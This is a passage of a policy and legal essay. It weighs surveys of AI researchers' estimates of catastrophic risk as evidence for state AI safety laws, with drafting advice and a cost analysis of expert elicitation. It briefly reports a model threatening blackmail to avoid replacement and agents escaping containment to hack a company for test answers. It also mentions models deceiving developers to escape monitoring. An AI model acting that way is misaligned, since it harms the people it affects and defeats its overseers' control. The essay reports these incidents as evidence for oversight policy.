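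### Why a second design counts for more than a bigger sample

A survey can misreport its population's opinions because chance decided who answered, or because its invitation list, wording and answer format pushed the result in one direction. A larger sample reduces only the first kind of error. If the design typically shifts the result by β and individual answers vary by σ, the typical error of one survey of *n* people is

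√(β² + σ²/*n*)

If *k* teams each design their own survey, and the *n* respondents are split equally among them, the typical error of the average result is

√(β²/*k* + σ²/*n*)

Suppose half of all researchers hold some opinion, and a survey's design typically moves the measured share by eight percentage points. One survey of 2,700 people would have a typical error of 8.1 points. Surveying 27,000 people would reduce the error only to 8.0 points, but averaging four independent surveys of 675 people each would reduce it to 4.1.

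Several surveys are better evidence than one only if the teams make different mistakes. If they copy each other's questions or invite the same people, their results may agree because they share a flaw. Even fully independent surveys would repeat any mistake that researchers share, so their agreement is evidence of what researchers think, not of how large the risk is.

### Surveys that share the outcome question

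The oldest poll on the subject dates from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. The poll did not ask for percentages. About half of those who answered this question called the risk "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial". Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* before describing their own.

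In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents to assume that machines would someday do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". ESPAI's outcome question, first used in 2016, is nearly identical.

Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses from the 549 people they approached (31%). Respondents gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 18%, which cannot be compared directly with ESPAI's 5% because that figure is a median. Two-thirds of the responses also came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 responded, and their mean was 8%, close to the 9% mean in the 2016 ESPAI survey.

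The results match reasonably well, although 29 people are too few to establish much. The surveys are also related, because Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as did Grace and some of the other people behind ESPAI.

The 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* is even more closely related to ESPAI. Two of its authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had co-written the paper on the 2016 ESPAI survey, and Open Philanthropy supported both projects. The team invited 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, of whom 20% responded. It also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. The 373 people who answered the outcome question came from both groups.

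Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, less than half of ESPAI's. Their other answers hardly differed from those of 2016. In both years, the median was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 10% for one that was bad on balance.

Part of the difference may come from the definition of HLMI. Newly invited researchers had to imagine machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas ESPAI asks about machines that can do every task. Some respondents may have thought the less capable machines were less dangerous. Because respondents tend to choose round numbers, a small difference in opinion could also show up as a jump from 2% to 5%. A witness who testifies that the median has been 5% since 2016 is likely to be asked about the 2019 result.

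### Catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues (2022) asked people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with various statements, rather than asking for probabilities. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That figure covers 327 people who had published regularly in the field, about 5% of those eligible.

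A developer can use this result to challenge the ESPAI finding. More than half of the ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and anyone who believes that should find such a catastrophe plausible. But when Michael and colleagues asked researchers whether a catastrophe was plausible, only a minority agreed that it was.

Differences in the questions could explain some of the gap. The statement about nuclear war had a deadline, and a respondent might not have counted a terrorist's use of AI as a decision made by an AI system. But the result also fits the suspicion that people type 5% when they mean "unlikely but worrying". The evidence better supports a state's claim that more than a third of respondents are seriously concerned. In ESPAI, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and a quite different question put to different researchers produced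 a similar share.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament differed from ESPAI in its participants, method and question. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers, who made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams over several months. The question was narrower, covering only human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

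The two groups' views moved only slightly closer after they shared what they knew, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly because they knew different things. This makes it difficult for either side in a lawsuit to argue that the other's experts have not heard the arguments.

In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive version with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After the groups had spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.12%. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might cause harm and how severe that harm would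 be.

A developer will prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. The state can reply that AI experts have recently forecast AI progress better than superforecasters have, or it can accept the lower number for the sake of argument. That number is still almost four times the one-in-a-thousand risk that Justice Stevens, in the Benzene case, thought a reasonable person might act to reduce.

### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

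The survey most independent of ESPAI comes from a University College London (UCL) team that thinks ESPAI asked the wrong kind of question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first. An opponent of an AI law is likely to cite that figure against ESPAI's 5% median, but the 3% is a share of researchers, while the 5% is a median estimate of the probability of extinction.

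In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers posted on a preprint website. This population was broader than ESPAI's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, a larger sample than ESPAI's but only 4.3% of those invited.

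The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 participants answered. The researchers sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The researchers counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though some of those answers may describe the kind of disaster that ESPAI's extinction questions cover. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%. That total would overstate concern about such disasters, because the alignment category also includes worries about relying on AI for important decisions today.

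The most common worry in the UCL survey, malicious use, accounted for 10.6%, and misinformation for 8.8%. When the ESPAI team asked directly about false information, 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL figures therefore don't show that 91% of researchers are unconcerned about misinformation, or that 97% are unconcerned about extinction.

People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so they may not mention a danger that they would take seriously if a probability question raised it. A homeowner asked for their biggest worry about the house may mention the damp, but also put the chance of a serious fire at 1% and pay for insurance every year. Similarly, a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and worry most about the fake videos already circulating.

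The UCL answers contradict any claim that extinction is researchers' main worry about AI, so a statute's findings should not suggest that it is. The ESPAI answers contradict the claim that only 3% of researchers think extinction is a real possibility. A single survey could ask both the open question and the probability question, with half the participants answering them in the opposite order. If many more people named extinction after estimating its probability, that would show how much the prompt affects their answers.

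### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a question like ESPAI's treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. In their view, it hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and doesn't let respondents describe the risks in their own terms. They also note that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. They cite research in the sociology of technology that predicts that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

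The objection to privileged access is the strongest, but it matters less if a state cites the answers only as evidence of concern. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation uses its own survey in much the same way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team explains that the answers are valuable because they show how people close to the technology see its risks, not because they predict anything.

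The complaint about hidden variety applies more to the headlines than to the question, because the median hides how far apart the ESPAI answers were. The UCL data show that respondents worry about different dangers, which is not the same as being uncertain, since two people can each be quite certain about a different danger.

O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to Grace's FAQ for a response about the methods of both surveys. Grace wanted to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The UCL question cannot show this because it let respondents name only one worry, so those who chose something else could not say whether extinction also worried them. ESPAI paid participants and had a higher response rate than the UCL survey, which did not pay them. ESPAI also kept 95% of those who started, compared with 70% for UCL.

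Both surveys found that researchers are hopeful overall. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. Half of the participants agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

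Some of the UCL answers may help a state more than the disagreement over extinction hurts it. Two-thirds of participants agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. About four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two other surveys. In one, of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits. In the other, by the Pew Research Center, AI experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

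### Panels and interviews

ESPAI surveyed largely different people in each round, so a change in its results may reflect a change in who answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. A state using the panel's June 2026 wave should work from the questionnaire, because the institute has already corrected its description of one question. The state should also check whether each question it relies on concerned extinction, a lesser harm or only what AI will be able to do.

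A Delphi study questions the same experts several times and shows them a summary of the group's anonymous answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts. The experts thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

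"Catastrophe" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so those numbers are less alarming relative to ESPAI's than they sound. The estimates for individual risks are also hard to combine. If 18 risks were unrelated and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts need not have believed the total was that high, but a lawyer should not add their answers together. The participants had seen one another's views by the last round, so their agreement in it was not independent.

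Interviews can show why researchers hold their views, which a percentage entered in a survey cannot. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, a group that ESPAI's conference lists may miss. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

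Their main explanation was that such systems would speed up every other danger, which came up in 18 interviews. In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A court that rejected the Dooner affidavit because its conclusions were unexplained would have more reasoning to examine here. It would also find disagreement, since 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt that progress would become explosive.

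The interviews cannot show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and had 25 participants, ten of whom they found through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field read and categorised the transcripts alone, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, but in the body of the paper only five clearly preferred them to fixed limits. A state defending a duty to publish test results should cite the narrower finding.

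The interviews also suggest that where researchers work affects what they are willing to say. A doctoral student said academics who bring up runaway AI progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants said AI companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Surveys could therefore understate concern if most respondents are academics, or overstate it if most work for AI companies.

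### How far the results agree

The table compares the surveys that asked about existential risk or a catastrophe of similar size, along with the interviews. It leaves out the Delphi study because its threshold was much lower.

| Survey | Population | Date | Number | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Two conference audiences, a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Chance that HLMI is extremely bad for humanity | Mean 18% (8% among the most-cited) |
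| *Forecasting AI Progress* | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2019–20 | 373 | 20% of new invitees | Same, with a different definition of HLMI | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Language-processing researchers | 2022 | 327 | About 5% of those eligible | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters and experts | 2022 | 169 | Selected participants | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Medians 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts) |
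| ESPAI | Authors at six AI venues | 2023 | 2,704 | 15% | Chance that HLMI is extremely bad for humanity | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | 2024 | 3,718 | 4.3% (all analysed responses) | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field and colleagues | Researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits | 2025 | 25 | 14% | Risks of automating AI research | 20 of 25 called it among the most severe and urgent |

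The share of researchers who appear concerned depends heavily on how strong a claim they are asked to endorse. Only 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 36% called a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. In ESPAI, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In Field's 2025 survey, more than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These results are consistent if most researchers consider catastrophe a legitimate concern but few consider it the most pressing one. Advocates on either side can find a survey with the percentage they want, so a judge should first compare the questions respondents were asked.

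The probability estimates agree less well. In the table, the medians for AI researchers and AI experts range from 2% to 5%, but they cover different outcomes and periods, and the superforecasters' median is much lower. All these groups answered in percentages, so the table cannot show whether researchers would give similar estimates in another format.

### Audiences chosen for their interest

Some surveys report far higher concern because of whom they asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with ESPAI's median of 5% on the original question. The event's organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked people to choose a range instead of writing in a number, but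 most of the tenfold difference probably arose because people who attend an event about a danger tend to be worried about it already.

A survey of leaders can have the same problem. In February 2026, participants in a summit on existential risk answered questions about AI, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The participants included prominent people in AI safety, whose opinions may be well informed. But a critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, and had asked them to read memos by leading supporters of those ideas before voting. The survey is useful evidence of what people in that movement think, but it cannot show what AI researchers as a whole think. A state that cited it as evidence of researchers' views would make its other evidence look less trustworthy.

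The opinions of national security experts can still be relevant, because they know more than most AI researchers about armed conflict and attacks on infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, surveyed 111 of them. According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93% favoured some regulatory standard. Asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone rogue in a cyber operation, 48% said it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to pay for the first ESPAI survey, also supported this one.

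*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, only about 35% preferred slower progress. Researchers may have changed their minds since then, or the new survey may have reached a more worried group or offered different choices. The headline doesn't show which explanation is right. Although the figure is relevant to policy, a legislature should leave it out of its record until it has the questionnaire, the invitation list and the response rate.

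## Writing the surveys into a legislative record

Lawmakers have argued for AI safety laws mainly by citing open letters, warnings from well-known scientists and tests of AI models. The findings California enacted in 2025 and those New York added in 2026 contain no survey figures. A legislature that wants to cite ESPAI therefore has few examples to follow, but it can learn from the records other legislatures built without citing the survey.

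### What lawmakers have cited

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty harms. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that such scenarios had "no basis in reality". In response, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, quotes a 2023 statement, signed by researchers and company leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also cites endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

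Two months later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opened with a letter in which AI company employees warned of possible human extinction. The committee copied most of its other evidence of danger from the Senate analysis, so the two reviews are not independent of each other.

The 2023 ESPAI results had been public since January 2024, and in one respect they would have been a better answer to the Chamber of Progress than an open letter. An open letter shows how many people signed it, but not how many refused or never saw it, while a survey also counts the people who disagree. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that the survey answers disprove this.

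Staff made small mistakes even with these simpler sources. The Assembly analysis attributes the employees' letter to current and former OpenAI staff, although two of its 13 signatories came from Google DeepMind. The Senate analysis quotes the extinction statement in full, but later cuts it off after "global priority", which removes the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

The record for California's next attempt, SB 53, was stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), relies on the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, and on experiments with particular models. In one test, a model that expected its developer to replace it threatened to blackmail an engineer. The analysis also reports that experts disagree considerably about the risk from rogue AI.

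The enacted findings are more cautious. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It cited an expert report commissioned by the governor and testimony from its own hearings.

New York's RAISE Act did not open with findings when it passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), added ten, which repeat California's "there is concern" language almost word for word but omit California's examples and references to a report and hearings. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

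Federal lawmakers have used similar evidence. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction begins with warnings from Hinton, Bengio and company leaders, and with two open letters. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a poll in which 74% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That poll shows that voters want regulation, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

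In September 2026, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action, as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. A court would ask Coxon what evidence supported the belief, as it would have asked Dooner in *Edenfield*.

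Even so, a witness may have quoted ESPAI to Congress. Anyone who wants to tell a court that none has would first need to search the written testimony, where a witness could have cited the survey without any member mentioning it.

### The drafting steps

1. Decide what the survey is supposed to prove. The claim it can support is that researchers are concerned. California and New York found that "there is concern" without saying whose, and a survey could fill that gap.

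2. Put the questionnaire, the invitation, the journal article, the preregistered plan and the anonymised data into the record, not only a press summary. The Florida Bar won without its methods in the record, but only by one vote. Staff should also save dated copies of web pages, because authors correct them.

3. Report all four questions, with the number of respondents, median and mean for each, and the range covered by the middle half of the answers. Lawmakers should fix any threshold in advance.

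4. Record the authors' own caveats and the surveys that point the other way. The committee report should list the weaknesses that Grace acknowledges, the lower estimates from the 2019 survey and the superforecasters, the UCL survey of researchers' main worries, and the sources of ESPAI's funding.

5. Question critics and supporters in public. Sanders held a one-hour private briefing for senators on AI dangers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A private briefing may inform senators, but a court cannot read a transcript that does not exist. A committee should hear the ESPAI team, a specialist in survey methods and someone who thinks the estimates are worthless. House Science Committee Democrats would have been useful witnesses on SB 1047, because they wrote that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and relied on immature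 methods for testing models.

6. Add evidence of another kind. In 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An investigator can check the logs of an incident like that, whereas nobody can check a respondent's 5%. Lawmakers should examine this evidence just as critically. The SB 53 analysis describes an exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, but it mentions no comparison group that used only a search engine.

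7. Fit the law's burden to the evidence, and record the milder options that lawmakers considered. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its author dropped mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes answered political opposition, but a record of them would also help the state under intermediate scrutiny.

The order matters because the committee's choice in the first step determines how much it has to prove in the others. A committee that starts with a striking number tends to look for a claim that fits it, and usually ends up claiming to know how large the risk is.

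### Two findings from the same survey

A weak finding might read:

> Experts say there is a 5% chance of extinction from artificial intelligence.

A defensible one takes more words:

> (a) In October 2023, a team led by AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six artificial intelligence venues in 2022. Fifteen percent of those contacted responded.
>
> (b) The team asked 1,321 respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." At least half answered 5 percent or more, and 47 percent answered 10 percent or more. The middle half of the answers ran from X percent to Y percent. Other respondents were asked two variants of the question, and their median answers were 5 percent and 10 percent.
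>
> (c) The lead author regards the answers as rough estimates. Some other surveys found lower estimates or more concern about different dangers.
>
> (d) The Legislature relies on this survey as evidence that many of the researchers who responded take the risk seriously, not as a measurement of the risk.
>
> (e) The tests and incidents in the committee report give further reasons for concern.

Staff would calculate X and Y from the public data. For a law drafted now, they should use the 2024 figures in the same structure.

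| Weak finding | Defensible finding | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts" | People who had published at six venues | The respondents are experts on AI, not on human extinction |
| "say there is" | Reports what respondents answered | The state has to defend only a fact about the survey |
| "a 5% chance" | Shares at 5 and 10 percent, with the middle half | One number hides the disagreement |
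| "extinction" | The full phrase from the questionnaire | Respondents also considered permanent disempowerment |
| No response rate | Fifteen percent | A judge should not learn it first from the developer |
| No limits | Paragraphs (c) and (d) | The state claims only what the survey can support |
| No other evidence | Paragraph (e) | The law can survive if the judge gives the survey little weight |

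Disclosing the surveys' weaknesses in paragraph (c) is safer for the state than omitting them, though some drafters will worry that it makes the developer's case. The developer will find the weaknesses anyway, and they will hurt the state more if it appears to have hidden them. Under *Turner*, a modest inference from an imperfect survey is also easier to defend than an ambitious one.

A better objection is that numbers in a statute go out of date. A legislature could put paragraphs (a) to (c) in the committee report and enact only (d) and (e), with a reference to the report. This would be close to what California did, except that the statute would identify whose concern it meant. This approach is probably best for most bills because it keeps the statute short and a new survey wouldn't make it look wrong.

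### What a legislature could commission instead

ESPAI asked thousands of people for quick answers. In a structured expert elicitation, analysts question a small group at length, require reasons and often test how well each expert judges uncertainty. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method that uses such tests.

The analysts first define the quantities they want estimated, precisely enough that everyone would agree on the answer if it became known. They choose experts through an open nomination process, then write at least ten or so test questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

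After some training, each expert gives three numbers for every question. There should be a 5% chance that the true value lies below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, and over many questions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into them. The analysts measure how far an expert's results depart from this pattern:

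*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that fell into range *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have. With *N* test questions, the expert's accuracy score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*NI*. This is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. Two experts who each answer ten questions might score as follows.

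| | Lowest range | Second | Third | Highest range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B was overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained about nine. The analysts multiply each expert's accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product sets the expert's weight in the combined estimate. Anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff gets no weight, so Expert B would probably have no influence.

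Colson and Cooke (2017) checked 33 such studies by using some of the test questions to weight the experts and the rest to score the combined estimates. Weighting experts by performance usually did better than weighting them equally.

Federal agencies have used elicitation for decades, though not always with Cooke's weights. In the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission used test questions in a joint study of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident. In a 2021 study, researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere used Cooke's method to estimate how many American illnesses come from food, water and other sources. In 2006, the Environmental Protection Agency consulted twelve experts on deaths from fine-particle pollution, but reported their answers separately instead of weighting them.

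No single federal manual governs the practice. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations, recommends consulting experts to fill gaps in knowledge about uncertainty. A January 2025 executive order restored the 2003 version of the circular, and staff should check for later changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has detailed guidelines for earthquake studies, in which experts challenge one another's models instead of having their judgments weighted by test scores. None of this guidance binds a state legislature, but following it would help show that the state had used a recognised method.

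The cost depends mostly on people's time. Suppose 20 experts each work three days at $2,000 a day, two analysts each work six months at $15,000 a month, and a workshop costs $40,000. The total is $340,000, about two and a half times the estimated amount the ESPAI team paid its 2023 respondents. A federal agency that asks ten or more people outside government the same questions may need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can add months.

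Finding good test questions is a bigger obstacle than money. Good test questions resemble the question that matters, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to ask about. Analysts could ask how a new model will score on a hacking test, or how many safety incidents developers will report next year. The answers would show who understands AI's abilities, but not who can judge whether humanity would survive them.

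The choice of test questions could decide the result, because the AI experts in the 2022 tournament estimated a much higher risk of extinction than the superforecasters did. Questions about AI progress would probably give more weight to the experts' estimate, and questions about politics to the superforecasters'. A developer's lawyer would point this out, and the analysts would have no neutral way to settle the dispute.

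An expert elicitation is more promising for the smaller disasters that current laws address. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Experts could estimate how often a model will help a novice complete a dangerous laboratory task, or how quickly a developer would notice if an agent escaped its controls. Experiments could answer some of these questions within a year or two. A legislature with $340,000 to spend would learn more from asking them than from commissioning another estimate of extinction risk.

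### A duty to publish safety plans

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The survey can help show that the danger such a law addresses isn't something a few activists invented, and the state does not have to prove how large the risk is to justify asking companies what they do about it. The tests and incidents in the record could show the same thing without the survey. The state also needs evidence that publication would help. California found that not all developers were reporting enough, a finding that supports a common standard and that no survey of extinction estimates could have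 established.

A duty to publish is a lighter burden, but it may still face a strict constitutional test because it compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other contested content. California would argue that SB 53 requires disclosures about product safety, and that courts are more lenient when the required disclosures are uncontroversial commercial facts. The developer could then use ESPAI to show that catastrophic risk is controversial, because the respondents disagreed widely. A state that expects this argument should require developers to report the tests they ran and the results, rather than their opinion of how dangerous AI is.

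### A ban on training large models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders announced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets safety rules, according to MeriTalk. A state might instead ban training any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the level at which SB 53 begins to apply.

If a court treated training as ordinary business conduct, rational-basis review would apply and the state would hardly need the survey. If the court found that the ban burdened speech, the survey could support only a small part of the case. The size of the risk would matter much more than it does for a disclosure law. A law is worth its cost only if

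*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the law removes, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the law's cost. If a ban costs a thousand times as much as a disclosure duty, it has to remove a thousand times as much risk. A disclosure duty could still be worthwhile if researchers had overestimated *p* a hundredfold, but a ban might not be.

The survey provides no estimate of *r*, and some of its answers count against a ban. In 2023, slightly more respondents preferred faster AI progress than slower. The survey's questions were also about what machines can do, not how much computing power went into training them, so it cannot justify a limit of 10^26 operations. In its brief, a developer would quote the Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, which conceded that models of that size "may end up being completely harmless".

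| What the state has to show | Duty to publish safety plans | Ban on training large models |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | The survey helps, alongside tests and incidents | The same |
| The danger is large enough | A number is unnecessary | The number matters, and the survey cannot prove it |
| The law would reduce the danger | Evidence that developers disclose too little | Evidence that large training runs cause the danger and that a ban would stop them |
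| A milder law would not be enough | Few milder laws exist | Evidence that testing, disclosure and licensing would fail |

Supporters of a ban can reply that by the time better evidence exists, it may be too late to act. The SB 53 analysis quotes a warning that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. That is a good argument for acting before a disaster, but neither it nor a 5% figure from a survey shows that a ban is the right action.

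Disclosure laws can also produce some of the missing evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of serious AI incidents from January 2027, and New York's new AI office must do the same from January 2028. A legislature that fears delay could pass a stricter limit now, to take effect only if developers report a specified kind of incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The state could then cite a documented event instead of a survey to defend the limit.
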